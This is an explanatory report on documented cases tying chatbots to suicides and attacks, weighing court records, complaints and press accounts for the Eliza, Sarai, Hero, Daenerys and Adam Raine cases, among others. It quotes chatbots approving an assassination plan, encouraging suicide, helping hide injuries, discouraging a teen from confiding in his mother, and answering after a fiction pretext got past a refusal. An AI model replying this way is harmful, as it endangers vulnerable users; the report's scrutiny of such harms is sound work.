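# What documented cases of chatbots implicated in violence and suicide reveal

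## What counts as a documented case?

Since 2023, relatives, police and lawyers have linked a growing number of suicides, killings and attacks to chatbots, programs that converse with people in text or speech. The products named most often are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Character.AI, an app on which people talk with invented characters. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the maker of Character.AI over the death of her son. Dozens of other plaintiffs, including several US states, have since filed suit, mostly against OpenAI. No court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an article on an app maker's website that reviews the court dockets.

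Without such verdicts, knowledge of these cases comes from other records, which vary greatly in quality. In some cases a court has seen the messages, while in others a grieving parent has described them to a reporter. The more of the conversation survives, and the more people without a stake in the outcome have checked it, the better documented a case is.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

The chatbots at issue run on large language models. Such a model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers set these numbers by training the model on a huge body of text rather than writing them by hand. The model predicts the next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more probable. After enough repetitions the model can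 continue almost any kind of writing, including legal briefs and love letters, but it has not yet been trained to be polite, useful or safe.

Further training on human judgements is supposed to do that. Raters read pairs of replies and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict the raters' choices, and its score steers the chatbot towards replies that people would prefer. Developers also train the model at this stage to refuse some requests and to answer carefully on dangerous subjects. But people tend to like agreement. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, warn that this kind of training favours agreeable replies, which may do harm when the user is suicidal. (They wrote their primer for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with industry members, which held the accompanying workshop at OpenAI's offices.)

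When a user sends a message, the model receives the company's instructions, then the conversation so far, then the new message. The instructions, which the user normally does not see, may set a tone, forbid certain subjects or assign a character to play. From all this text the model computes likely continuations and picks among them piece by piece, with an element of chance, so identical input can produce different replies. The numbers inside the model do not change during the conversation, but the text it receives grows. After several hundred hopeless messages from both sides, a question can get a very different reply from the one it would get in a fresh chat.

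Many products store notes about the user or material from earlier chats and insert them into new conversations. Saltz and Leibowicz write that this memory can be useful, such as for following a person's progress, but also dangerous, because it can carry a delusion from one conversation into the next.

A screenshot of a shocking reply leaves out most of the text that produced it, and replaying the conversation may be impossible once the model has been retired. Most of the suits against OpenAI concern GPT-4o, which the company released in May 2024 and retired in February 2026, according to *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

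### Companion apps, assistants and safeguards

Companion apps such as Character.AI, Replika and Chai sell an ongoing relationship with a character. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude take on any task. Dupré (2026) reports in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions of Users* that researchers writing in *JMIR Mental Health* use much the same division.

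People do not use chatbots only for their intended purposes. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of mental harm that people had sent to a support group. Companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, at 20 per cent, even though 68 per cent of the reports involved ChatGPT and only 8 per cent involved Character.AI. Users' age may distinguish the products better than purpose does, at least in press coverage. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles. Of these, 51 concerned ChatGPT, mostly with adult users, and 10 concerned Character.AI, all with minors.

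Companies build safeguards into both kinds of product. A safeguard is any training, filter or feature meant to stop harmful replies or get a user help. Some safeguards are part of the model's training. Others are separate programs that check messages for signs of self-harm or violence and flag messages or accounts that score as risky. A flag may trigger a crisis referral, which directs the user to a helpline, an emergency service or a trusted person, or it may send the conversation to human reviewers.

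What happens after that depends on the company. Under the public policies that Saltz and Leibowicz compared in February 2026, Google would show crisis resources and end the conversation, while OpenAI would offer sympathy and calming exercises along with the helpline. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might refer a case to the police if its reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It was not referring cases of self-harm, citing privacy.

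A crisis referral in a chat log is weaker evidence of protection than it may look. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call a helpline is not a safety plan, which is a written list of warning signs, coping strategies and contacts that clinicians draw up with a patient. They also report that OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged difficulty keeping safeguards reliable over long conversations. A log can contain many referrals and, later in the conversation, the replies that a family is suing over.

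### The evidence, from strongest to weakest

Court findings are the strongest evidence, because both sides have had the chance to challenge the evidence at trial before a judge or jury decides a disputed fact. Sentencing remarks, in which a judge explains a criminal sentence, carry similar weight on the defendant's actions and state of mind. Chat messages have come before a criminal court in at least one such case, that of a 21-year-old British man who, according to *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II and had discussed it with a Replika character. But the chatbot's maker is not a party to such a trial, so a judge may describe the chatbot without having heard the company's side.

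A judge deciding whether a lawsuit can go ahead assumes the plaintiff's account is true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy, so a ruling that lets the suit proceed is not a finding of fact. The Florida mother won a ruling like this in May 2025. It let most of her claims proceed to the exchange of evidence, Moen writes, "which is a long way from ruling that they were true". Her suit ended in a settlement, which establishes even less about the facts because the parties stop before anyone decides them.

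Coroners investigate sudden or unexplained deaths and establish who died, when and how. Their findings can settle whether a death was a suicide, and in some countries coroners may add a warning about a product or service. But they do not decide who must pay damages, and a coroner who has no reason to examine the dead person's phone will find nothing about a chatbot.

Witnesses who testify under oath can be punished for lying and are usually cross-examined. A psychiatrist can describe a defendant's delusions, and an employee can say what the company knew and when. But either can give only an opinion on what the user would have done without the chatbot.

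A complete log is better evidence of what the chatbot wrote than any witness's account. It shows who raised the subject of death, how the replies changed over the months and whether crisis referrals appeared. It is weaker than testimony only in that nobody can cross-examine it. The user may have been joking, writing fiction or lying, and people in danger do lie to chatbots. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by a writer who, while suicidal, told a chatbot that he was a student doing research. A log also doesn't record what friends and family were saying in the same weeks. Even a complete log from the user's side may lack the hidden instructions and the flags, which only the company holds.

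Most of what the public has read of these conversations comes from excerpts in complaints, the documents that open lawsuits and set out the plaintiffs' allegations. The quotations are usually real, but they were chosen by lawyers whose job is to win. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, a father counts 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how long the sessions were or who used the words first. Several complaints can also amount to one piece of evidence. Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the eight complaints.

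Press accounts from relatives are the weakest kind of documentation, though often the earliest. Relatives know the person and often find the chats, but they are also looking back after a catastrophe for anything that might explain it. Only 4 of the 71 articles in the review by Chung and colleagues mentioned any alternative explanation. Of the 61 articles whose evidence the reviewers could classify, 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots, 8 on family testimony, 7 on lawsuits and 1 on a police or medical record. The logs and screenshots often came from the families, and a screenshot shows only part of a conversation.

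### Four kinds of alleged involvement

"Linked to a chatbot" can mean very different things. The allegations fall into four kinds, and one case may involve several of them.

A chatbot encouraged the act if it urged, praised or romanticised a suicide or an attack, or approved of a plan for one. It supplied information if it gave facts or instructions useful for carrying out the act, even in a neutral tone. When a chatbot supplied information, it matters whether the user disguised the purpose and whether the same facts were easy to find with a web search.

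A chatbot reinforces a delusion when it affirms or elaborates a false belief that the user holds against all evidence, for instance that a relative is persecuting them. The plaintiffs allege that the belief led to violence or death, even if the chatbot never mentioned either.

Some allegations concern a failure to act on warning signs, often by the company more than the chatbot. The claim may be that the chatbot carried on when it should have stopped or referred the user to help, or that staff saw a flag and told nobody. Families of victims of the February 2026 attack at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account and failed to report her to the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI has said that the activity did not meet its threshold for going to the police. A chat log cannot settle such a dispute, though the company's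 internal records might.

The eight states make similar complaints, which Bernard and Hendrix summarize as accusing ChatGPT of promoting, assisting with or failing to discourage violence and suicide, and of encouraging delusions. Classifying real cases is harder than defining the categories. Clinicians worked in pairs to code the 185 reports for Morrin and colleagues, and the study measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They reached only moderate agreement, with a kappa of 0.52 on whether the chatbot had validated the user's beliefs and 0.44 on whether it had encouraged harm.

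None of the four amounts to causing a death. The Star reports that OpenAI, in its first formal answer to any of these suits, denied that its technology had caused the suicide in question.

This report covers suicide and violence against others. It excludes accidents, as well as deaths that plaintiffs blame on drug or medical advice from a chatbot. The Star, for example, describes a student whose mother says that ChatGPT coached him in drug use; OpenAI replied that the exchanges took place on a version it no longer offers. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers a suit by parents who say that the chatbot designed a plan for reducing their daughter's medication.

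### How many cases there are

The latest count of lawsuits is 33, the number against OpenAI that the California courts had coordinated before one San Francisco judge by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Focal News is a minor outlet, but the figure fits the trend. The coordination began with 12 suits in February, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The 33 exclude suits by the states, suits against other companies, and suits in federal court, where seven Tumbler Ridge families sued in April.

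A broader count, covering suits over consumer harm and wrongful death, put OpenAI's total at more than 50 on 4 September 2026 (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). The two totals overlap, so adding them would count some suits twice. Counting suits can overstate the number of incidents, since 30 of the suits in the larger total were new ones over the single attack in Tumbler Ridge. It can also understate the number, since a state's complaint can cover many harmed users and most deaths never lead to a suit.

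The most careful published count of incidents comes from Chung and colleagues, who identified 36 distinct cases in 71 articles. The count is already old, since the last article dates from 19 January 2026, and it includes people who went to hospital and survived. The same review's figure of 35 suicides could be misleading because it counts articles, several of which may describe the same death.

The search method also causes such a count to miss cases. The reviewers read only English and French and screened the first 100 Google News results for each query. Their search went back to November 2022, but the oldest article they included is from September 2025, even though newspapers had covered deaths linked to companion apps well before then. Of the 45 articles with usable information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit, which suggests that a death has little chance of being counted if the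 family never contacts a lawyer.

Reports collected directly from people add other cases but have different weaknesses. Four of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed described a suicide, and five described harm to others. The senders had chosen to report harm, and nobody verified what they wrote. The researchers say the reports do not show how common such harm is or what caused it. Because the support group removed names before sharing the data, an outsider cannot tell how many of these cases are also among the 36 from the press.

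Any list of cases leaves out deaths after which nobody read the chats. It may also include deaths in which the chatbot made no difference. Morrin and colleagues cite a figure of about 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone, and some of those people would have died by suicide whatever it wrote.

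## What happened in the companion-app cases?

Some of the earliest publicised cases involve companion apps, and outsiders can verify far more about some than others. A judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence in one case, while nearly everything known about another comes from a widow who spoke to a newspaper on condition of anonymity.

### A Belgian man and "Eliza"

The widow told her story under the name Claire in La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023). Her husband, "Pierre", was a health researcher in his thirties with two young children. Over about two years he had become obsessed with climate change. He put his doctorate aside, drew away from his family, turned to religion and came to believe that only technology could save the planet. About a year earlier, long before he found the chatbot, Claire had pushed him to go to an emergency department. The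 psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep or treat him.

Six weeks before his death he began talking to a character called Eliza on Chai, an app that offers many characters and lets users write their own. By the end he was using it morning and night. La Libre's journalist, who read the saved conversations, found that Eliza almost always went along with his reasoning and never contradicted him. When he worried about his wife and children, Eliza replied that they were dead. It told him he loved it more than Claire and that he and Eliza would live together in paradise. He spoke of sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet.

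In the last exchange, Eliza asked, "If you wanted to die, why didn't you do it sooner?" He answered that he probably hadn't been ready. It asked whether he still wanted to join it, and he said he did. He asked for a hug, and "Certainly" was the last thing it wrote to him.

Claire is convinced that he would be alive without Eliza, and La Libre reports that a psychiatrist he saw occasionally agreed. Other journalists were less sure. Verheyden (2023), in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?*, explained why the Flemish broadcaster VRT had not reported the story, although it had known of the case for weeks. Its reporters had asked the family's intermediary whether the man had been ill before he found Eliza, might have been psychotic, or was taking medication that affects behaviour. The intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive. Verheyden thinks the published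 excerpt shows at most that the chatbot did not stop him. That seems to understate what Eliza did, since it asked a suicidal man why he had waited and whether he still wanted to join it. But Verheyden is right that a few lines from six weeks of conversations cannot show how they affected the man, and nobody has publicly answered VRT's questions.

Mieke De Ketelaere, a Belgian AI specialist who had seen the chats, suspected that people were amusing themselves at Pierre's expense through the chatbot, but she had no evidence that anyone had targeted him. She told Lovens (2023), in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*, that some of Eliza's replies, such as "Oh, God no…", sounded too human. She had also found that developers on the platform could feed it extracts of human dialogue. Her theory deserves less weight because a language model that has learned from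 human conversation writes such replies without human help.

Chai's founders had a simpler explanation for Eliza's manner, which was that they had trained the model to behave that way. The app ran on GPT-J, an open-source model from EleutherAI that Chai had trained further on human feedback. Thomas Rianlan, a co-founder, told Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. This was an admission about Chai's training goals, but not that the training caused the death. His colleague William Beauchamp said that after hearing of the suicide, they worked around the clock to add a helpful text beneath unsafe conversations. When Vice tested the app after this change, it still gave dangerous answers to a user who asked for help in dying. Reporters at De Standaard,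 in an article translated as *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*, asked a Chai character whether they should kill themselves and got the reply "If you want to die, go ahead." These tests are evidence about the product, but they can't establish what remains unknown about Pierre's case.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and "Sarai"

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was armed and wearing a metal mask, and said he was there to kill the Queen. He surrendered when the officer challenged him. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, so no jury weighed the evidence. But the judge had to decide what Chail's state of mind had been in order to sentence him, and the three psychiatrists who gave evidence disagreed. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) sets out Chail's chats, illness and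 planning in one chronology, which makes this by far the best-documented of the companion-app cases.

Chail joined Replika on 2 December 2021. He had already searched online for the royal family's Christmas arrangements in September and bought his weapon on 9 November. Hilliard found that he had conceived the plan earlier in 2021 and had applied for military and police jobs partly to get close to the royal family. Replika therefore cannot have given him the idea, but it may have affected his resolve over the last three weeks.

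In that time Chail exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, the companion he had created, or over 200 a day, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. He told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked if it still loved him. "Absolutely I do," it replied. When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it answered "That's very wise" and added that he was very well trained. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right.

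The prosecution had selected messages for the court and shared them with journalists. The judge's remarks include others in which Sarai, despite having approved of the attack, discouraged Chail from dying. On 11 December, Chail said that he would probably die once he had achieved his purpose. Sarai replied that it wanted to prevent that, and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve, he said that he would die the next day. Sarai told him that it would never let that happen, but it also agreed that they would be united in death. Chail told the police that he had given himself up because he remembered Sarai saying that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this explanation.

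Chail was also seriously ill. He told doctors that since childhood he had seen or heard four figures, three men and a woman, whom he thought of as angels. He came to believe that Sarai was the woman. Two psychiatrists who had treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he had become psychotic, meaning he had lost contact with reality. The prosecution's expert, Nigel Blackwood, thought Chail had known the figures were imaginary and was lonely, angry and seeking notoriety. Hilliard mostly agreed with the treating doctors. He found that by Christmas Day Chail was psychotic and depressed, and that his belief in an angel who spoke through the app was a delusion. He also concluded that Chail probably had an autism spectrum disorder.

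But the judge found that the psychosis began no earlier than September 2021, after Chail had formed his plan. He said that mental illness had attached itself to an existing preoccupation rather than producing the idea of killing the Queen. He reduced the sentence because of the illness but still held Chail significantly responsible, and imposed nine years in custody and five more on licence. Chail was to stay in hospital until he had received the treatment he needed.

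The experts disagreed less about the chatbot's influence than about the diagnosis. One of the treating psychiatrists thought that Chail, lonely and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to its apparent encouragement. Blackwood, who disputed that Chail was psychotic, agreed that the chatbot's supportive replies might have bolstered Chail's intentions. Hilliard reported both opinions but made no finding of his own that Sarai strengthened the plan, and the sentence did not depend on one. News reports that the chatbot encouraged Chail are accurate about its messages, but any claim that it changed what he did goes further than the judge's findings.

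Replika's maker, which was not on trial, had not responded to the BBC's requests for comment when its article appeared. The BBC quoted the app's terms, which state that the company sells software to improve mood and emotional wellbeing and does not provide medical or mental health care.

### Juliana Peralta and "Hero"

Juliana Peralta, of Thornton, Colorado, was a 13-year-old honour-roll student who loved art. In August 2023 she downloaded Character.AI, which Apple's store then rated for ages 12 and up. Her parents knew she had some anxiety and noticed her growing distant, and her mother, Cynthia Montoya, made an appointment with a therapist. Juliana killed herself in November, less than three months after she started using the app and about a week before the appointment. The app was open on her phone when police came to the house, but her family didn't learn until 2025 that she had discussed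 suicide on it.

She confided mostly in Hero, a character modelled on one from the video game *Omori*. A consultant recovered the conversations from her phone, and two news organisations have read about 300 pages of them, which makes this record much stronger evidence than the selected quotations in a complaint. CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025) reports that 60 Minutes counted 55 times she told Hero that she felt suicidal.

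The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025) describes loyal, cheerful replies from Hero, which did not urge Juliana to die. When she felt left out by her friends, Hero promised never to leave her out. When she wrote that there was no hope and that she was going to write a suicide letter, it begged her to stop and added, "We have to work through this together, you and I." It also suggested that she tell people in her life how she felt and advised her to keep her therapy appointment.

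Juliana's parents filed a lawsuit in September 2025. Their main complaint is that the company never pointed her to help, told them, alerted the authorities or stopped the chat. In CBS News' *Colorado family sues AI chatbot company after daughter's suicide* (2025), Montoya described Hero's replies as pep talks and said her daughter might as well have been telling a wall. A Character.AI spokesperson confirmed part of the complaint, telling the Post that the company first added a pop-up directing users to a suicide helpline around October 2024, almost a year after Juliana's death.

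The parents also allege that the app cut Juliana off from her family and friends. They say Hero kept encouraging her to return to the app. But Hero also told her to talk to people. Montoya has said that the app was the only place where Juliana expressed a wish to die. The Post found that she had also posted about her mental health on Discord and TikTok, and that one post appeared to refer to suicide, though her mother discovered these posts much later.

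Montoya also alleges that between 10 and 20 other characters had sexually explicit conversations with her daughter, Juliana, and that Juliana started none of them. The published excerpts from the chats with Hero cannot confirm or refute this.

Character.AI expressed sympathy to the family and said it invests "tremendous resources" in safety, including self-harm resources and features for minors. The parents also sued Google because it had licensed the technology and rehired the app's founders. Google replied that the two companies were separate and that it had never designed or managed Character.AI's models. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Law360's case page for *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025).

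Juliana and the boy in the next case both wrote "I will shift" repeatedly in their journals. In some online forums, "shifting" means moving one's consciousness from this reality to a desired one. In their complaint, quoted by Futurism, Juliana's parents concede that she may have learned the term elsewhere, but they allege that Hero reinforced the idea. A lawyer whose firm brought the Peralta suit noticed the resemblance while reading Juliana's notebooks. The journal entries exist independently of the lawsuits, but this interpretation of them comes from the litigation.

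### Sewell Setzer III and "Daenerys"

Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, was 14 when he began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023. He used it for ten and a half months, mostly to talk with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen. He role-played under names such as Daenero. The relationship was romantic, and some of the role-play was sexual. The character asked him to stay faithful to it and to ignore other women. He wrote in his journal that he had fallen in love and could not go a day without it.

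His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that the app caused his decline. He withdrew to his room, gave up basketball, slept badly and got into trouble at school. In late 2023 he had five sessions with a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and, not knowing about Character.AI, suspected that social media was the cause. On 23 February 2024 his parents took his phone away. In a journal entry he described how painful it was to have "Dany" constantly on his mind. Five days later he found the phone and opened the app.

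The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), which let most of Garcia's suit proceed, includes the messages that followed. Sewell promised to come home to Daenerys and said he loved her. The character replied that it loved him too and asked him to come home as soon as possible. "What if I told you I could come home right now?" he wrote. It answered, "... please do my sweet king". Moments later he fatally injured himself.

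The judge took these facts from the complaint without testing them. The complaint cites a police report for the last exchange. Other parts of the log are less reliable because Character.AI let users edit a character's replies. Garcia's lawyers acknowledged that some of the recovered messages were labeled "edited", so they could not tell what the original replies had been.

The dispute is over what the final exchange meant, and whether the character in any sense understood that Sewell was talking about dying. Nobody has seriously disputed the wording. Garcia's side reads the reply as encouragement to die, and points to an earlier conversation in which Sewell told Daenerys that he was thinking of suicide. According to the complaint, the character returned to the subject repeatedly and asked if he had a plan. When he expressed doubts about it, the character replied, "That's not a reason not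 to go through with it." A person who remembered that conversation would have had reason to be alarmed when Sewell suddenly offered to come home at once.

The last four messages do not mention death, though, and taken alone they fit a story in which a lover returns to his queen. In another exchange in the judge's order, Sewell promised Daenerys that he would keep living and keep trying to get back to her. This supports the innocent reading, because there he linked returning to her with staying alive. If he believed in shifting, "home" may have meant something to him that neither reading quite captures.

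The earlier talk of suicide may not have been in the text the model received when it produced its reply, because the conversation may have grown too long or he may have started a new one. The company's records could show whether that warning was included. Even if it was, "understood" may be the wrong word for a program that computes a likely next line for Daenerys, and a loving welcome was a very likely one.

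In court, Character.AI and its co-defendants mainly argued that free-speech protections barred the claims and that the app was not a product under product liability law. The case settled before anyone had to prove either reading of "home". The company told Fortune (2025) that its safety team moderated characters using blocklists and user reports, but a blocklist would probably not have caught any word in the last exchange. The company has since ended open-ended chat for users under 18.

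In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) accused the companies of designing chatbots to hook children through humanlike mannerisms, constant validation and a detailed memory. The ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot* reports that her complaint quotes the app's marketing as promising "AIs that feel alive". The phrase shows that the company was selling lifelike chatbots, but it does not show that anyone there expected a death.

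### What the cases have in common

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old who had begun to have episodes of confusion, died in March 2025 after a fall in New Jersey while hurrying to catch a train. He was going to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot character that had repeatedly told him it was real and had given him an address in New York. His death was an accident, but he too had set out to join a character he had been having a romance with.

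In the other four cases, the person also returned day after day to one character with a consistent personality. Because the character's description is part of the model's input, the model tends to produce whatever that character would plausibly say. Eliza, Sarai and Daenerys were devoted lovers, and Hero was a loyal friend. Such characters would plausibly respond with affection to almost any message, including one that a stranger would find alarming.

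Sometimes the character's affection led it to plead with the user to live, as Sarai and Hero both did. But a character that loves the user can also welcome being together forever, and Sarai expressed both sentiments in one conversation with Chail. Neither response was based on an assessment of how much danger he was in.

Role-play makes that danger harder to recognise. Sarai had proposed a romantic role-play a few days before Chail wrote about killing the Queen, and he called himself a Sith, a kind of villain from *Star Wars*. Much of what he wrote could have passed for a game. The paradise in Pierre's chats and the home in Sewell's could also belong to a story, and plenty of people write such stories without meaning to act on them. But Juliana used the word "suicide" and said that she had no hope, and Hero still answered her in character.

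## What happened in the suicides after long use of ChatGPT?

Some users have confided in ChatGPT as heavily as others have in chatbots with invented characters they could get attached to. Adam Raine, Zane Shamblin and Amaurie Lacey first used it for schoolwork, and Alice Carrier wanted help with computers and gaming consoles. All four later talked to it about suicide and killed themselves between April and July 2025. Their families are suing OpenAI. Adam's chats have been published most extensively, because his parents have quoted them at length in court and shared them with several news organisations.

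### Adam Raine's conversations

Adam, who was 16 and lived in southern California, died on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, filed their original *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, filed in October, contains a detailed chronology of his chats and accuses OpenAI of knowingly relaxing its rules on self-harm. The family's lawyers told TIME (2025) that this changed their theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

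He began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. He also asked it about universities and medical careers, and in October he used it to study California's driving rules. Late that autumn he wrote that he felt lonely, bored and anxious. He said that his dog and grandmother had died and that he felt nothing. ChatGPT explained that numbness can protect people after a loss and offered to talk more. He told it that life was meaningless, but that he lived for his family and wanted to see how their lives unfolded.

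In December he wrote that he found it calming to know he could kill himself if something went terribly wrong. This is the earliest disclosure of suicidal thoughts for which his parents give a date. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". A therapist might say something similar before asking whether he had a plan, but the three sentences the lawyers quote contain no such question.

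From January, the parents allege, ChatGPT answered his questions about methods in detail and only sometimes added crisis resources. But when he asked on 10 March whether it would consider him suicidal, it told him that he was describing suicidal ideation and that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". Eleven days later he asked for practical details. ChatGPT resisted at first and gave crisis resources, but it answered after he said that he was building a character. It had already offered to help if he was asking for a piece of writing, so the lawyers argue that it had taught him the excuse.

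Adam made his first attempt that night. His parents say he made three more by 4 April. After the first, he wrote that he felt like an idiot. ChatGPT consoled him partly by pointing out that he had made a plan and followed through, which comes close to praising the attempt. After the second, he sent a photo of an injury and asked if anyone would notice it, and ChatGPT suggested how to hide it. He then wrote that he had tried to let his mother see the mark and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT replied, "You're not invisible to me. I saw it. I see you."

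After the third attempt, on 27 March, ChatGPT warned him that he was in serious danger even if he felt fine, and suggested medical attention. A few hours later he described a difficult conversation with his mother about his mental health. ChatGPT replied that it was "okay—and honestly wise" not to open up to her about this kind of pain for now. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

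This exchange seems the most damaging to OpenAI of everything the family has published. Adam had thought of a way to get somebody to stop him, and ChatGPT argued against it. It offered to think through who might be safest to talk to in real life, but added that they could also keep it "just here, just us".

In another much-quoted reply, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", whereas it had seen everything. The introduction to the amended complaint presents this as an effort to displace his brother. Tuquero (2025), a PolitiFact reporter who saw portions of the transcripts, also quotes the message before it, in which Adam wrote that his brother was only "friends with what I show him". ChatGPT was agreeing with Adam's own idea and putting it in stronger terms, which may have been no less harmful than criticizing his brother unprompted.

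On 4 April he sent photographs of fresh injuries. ChatGPT gave first-aid advice and suggested he get them checked, but did not insist when he made light of them. Two days later they discussed a "beautiful suicide", and ChatGPT compared methods by how they would look and called his plan "darkly poetic". The next day, when he said he might go to the first day of school, see if anything changed, and then do it, ChatGPT answered that this made complete sense.

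Adam also worried that his parents would blame themselves. ChatGPT told him that their grief did not mean he owed them survival, and offered to help him write them a letter. The lawyers date this exchange to the early hours of 10 April in one passage and to five days before his death in another.

On his last night, ChatGPT helped him take alcohol from his parents' cabinet without waking them. At 4.33 a.m. he sent it a photograph of what he had prepared and asked whether it would work. ChatGPT told him it could, offered to improve it, and added that they could talk about whatever was behind the question. When he stated his purpose, it replied that it knew what he was asking and wouldn't look away, and told him he was "tired of being strong in a world that hasn't met you halfway". His mother found his body a few hours later.

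The lawyers quote parts of that last reply in several places, but only one of these passages includes a line in which ChatGPT asked him to talk "before you lean into anything final". ChatGPT also mentioned in the reply that he had given 1 August as the date he would die, so the text it was working from may have suggested that he still had months. Neither point excuses a technical answer to that photograph, but both show how much the choice of excerpt matters, even in a case with this many published messages.

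### What OpenAI's systems flagged, and its reply

According to the amended complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, and the rate rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. Fewer than half of the flagged messages, 181, scored above 50 per cent, and 23 scored above 90 per cent. The photograph from his last night scored zero. His parents say OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

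These flags gave more reason to alert someone than a single weak flag would, because they accumulated for months on one account and ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that the user was 16. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT.

The lawyers also counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. This comparison is less informative than it looks because ChatGPT's replies could be very long (the one about his brother was 384 words) and the count may include every reference to a suicide helpline.

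OpenAI's lawyers say that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The Washington Post found 74 warnings against suicide and 243 mentions of one method in his account data, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own*. The lawyers' count probably differs from the Post's count of warnings because they measure different things. Adam's father also saw helpline messages "again and again" in the chats, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI.

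In the week Adam's family sued, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can fail in long conversations. This fits some of Adam's chats, but his parents' lawyers say that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange.

OpenAI disputes the family's reading of the chats as a whole. In its formal answer, quoted by Claims Journal (2025), the company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and pointed to Adam's reports of having had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The family's own excerpts support the second point, since he told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. He had also lost his place on the basketball team and moved to online schooling because of a bowel condition.

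The company also cited Adam's statements to ChatGPT that he had reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him. But his father, Matthew Raine (2025), told the US Senate that the family had no idea Adam was suicidal. When they got into his phone about a week after his death, they expected to find bullying or trouble on social media. Adam and his father could both have been sincere. Someone who lets a parent glimpse a mark without mentioning it may feel they are crying for help, but the parent could easily miss it.

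In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the Raine family's first filing had used "selective portions" of the chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, which keeps them from the public. According to OpenAI, the family then chose to keep only some of them sealed, leaving the court to decide what to release. The Raines evidently did not think the fuller record would destroy their case.

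### Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey and Joshua Enneking

On 6 November 2025 four more families sued OpenAI over suicides, including the families of Zane, Amaurie and Joshua. Their lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) published summaries with selected quotations from the chats. OpenAI said that month that it was reviewing the filings. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment on all such suits, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

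Zane Shamblin, 23, had two degrees from Texas A&M University. When he asked ChatGPT in an early chat how it was going, it replied that it was just a computer program and had no feelings. Later, he and ChatGPT told each other "I love you". On the night of 24 July 2025, he talked to it for about four hours while sitting by a lake with a suicide note. It called him a king and a hero, praised the note as a "mission statement", and told him that his childhood cat was waiting on the other side. He sent his last message at 4.11 a.m., and ChatGPT's reply ended with "rest easy, king. you did good."

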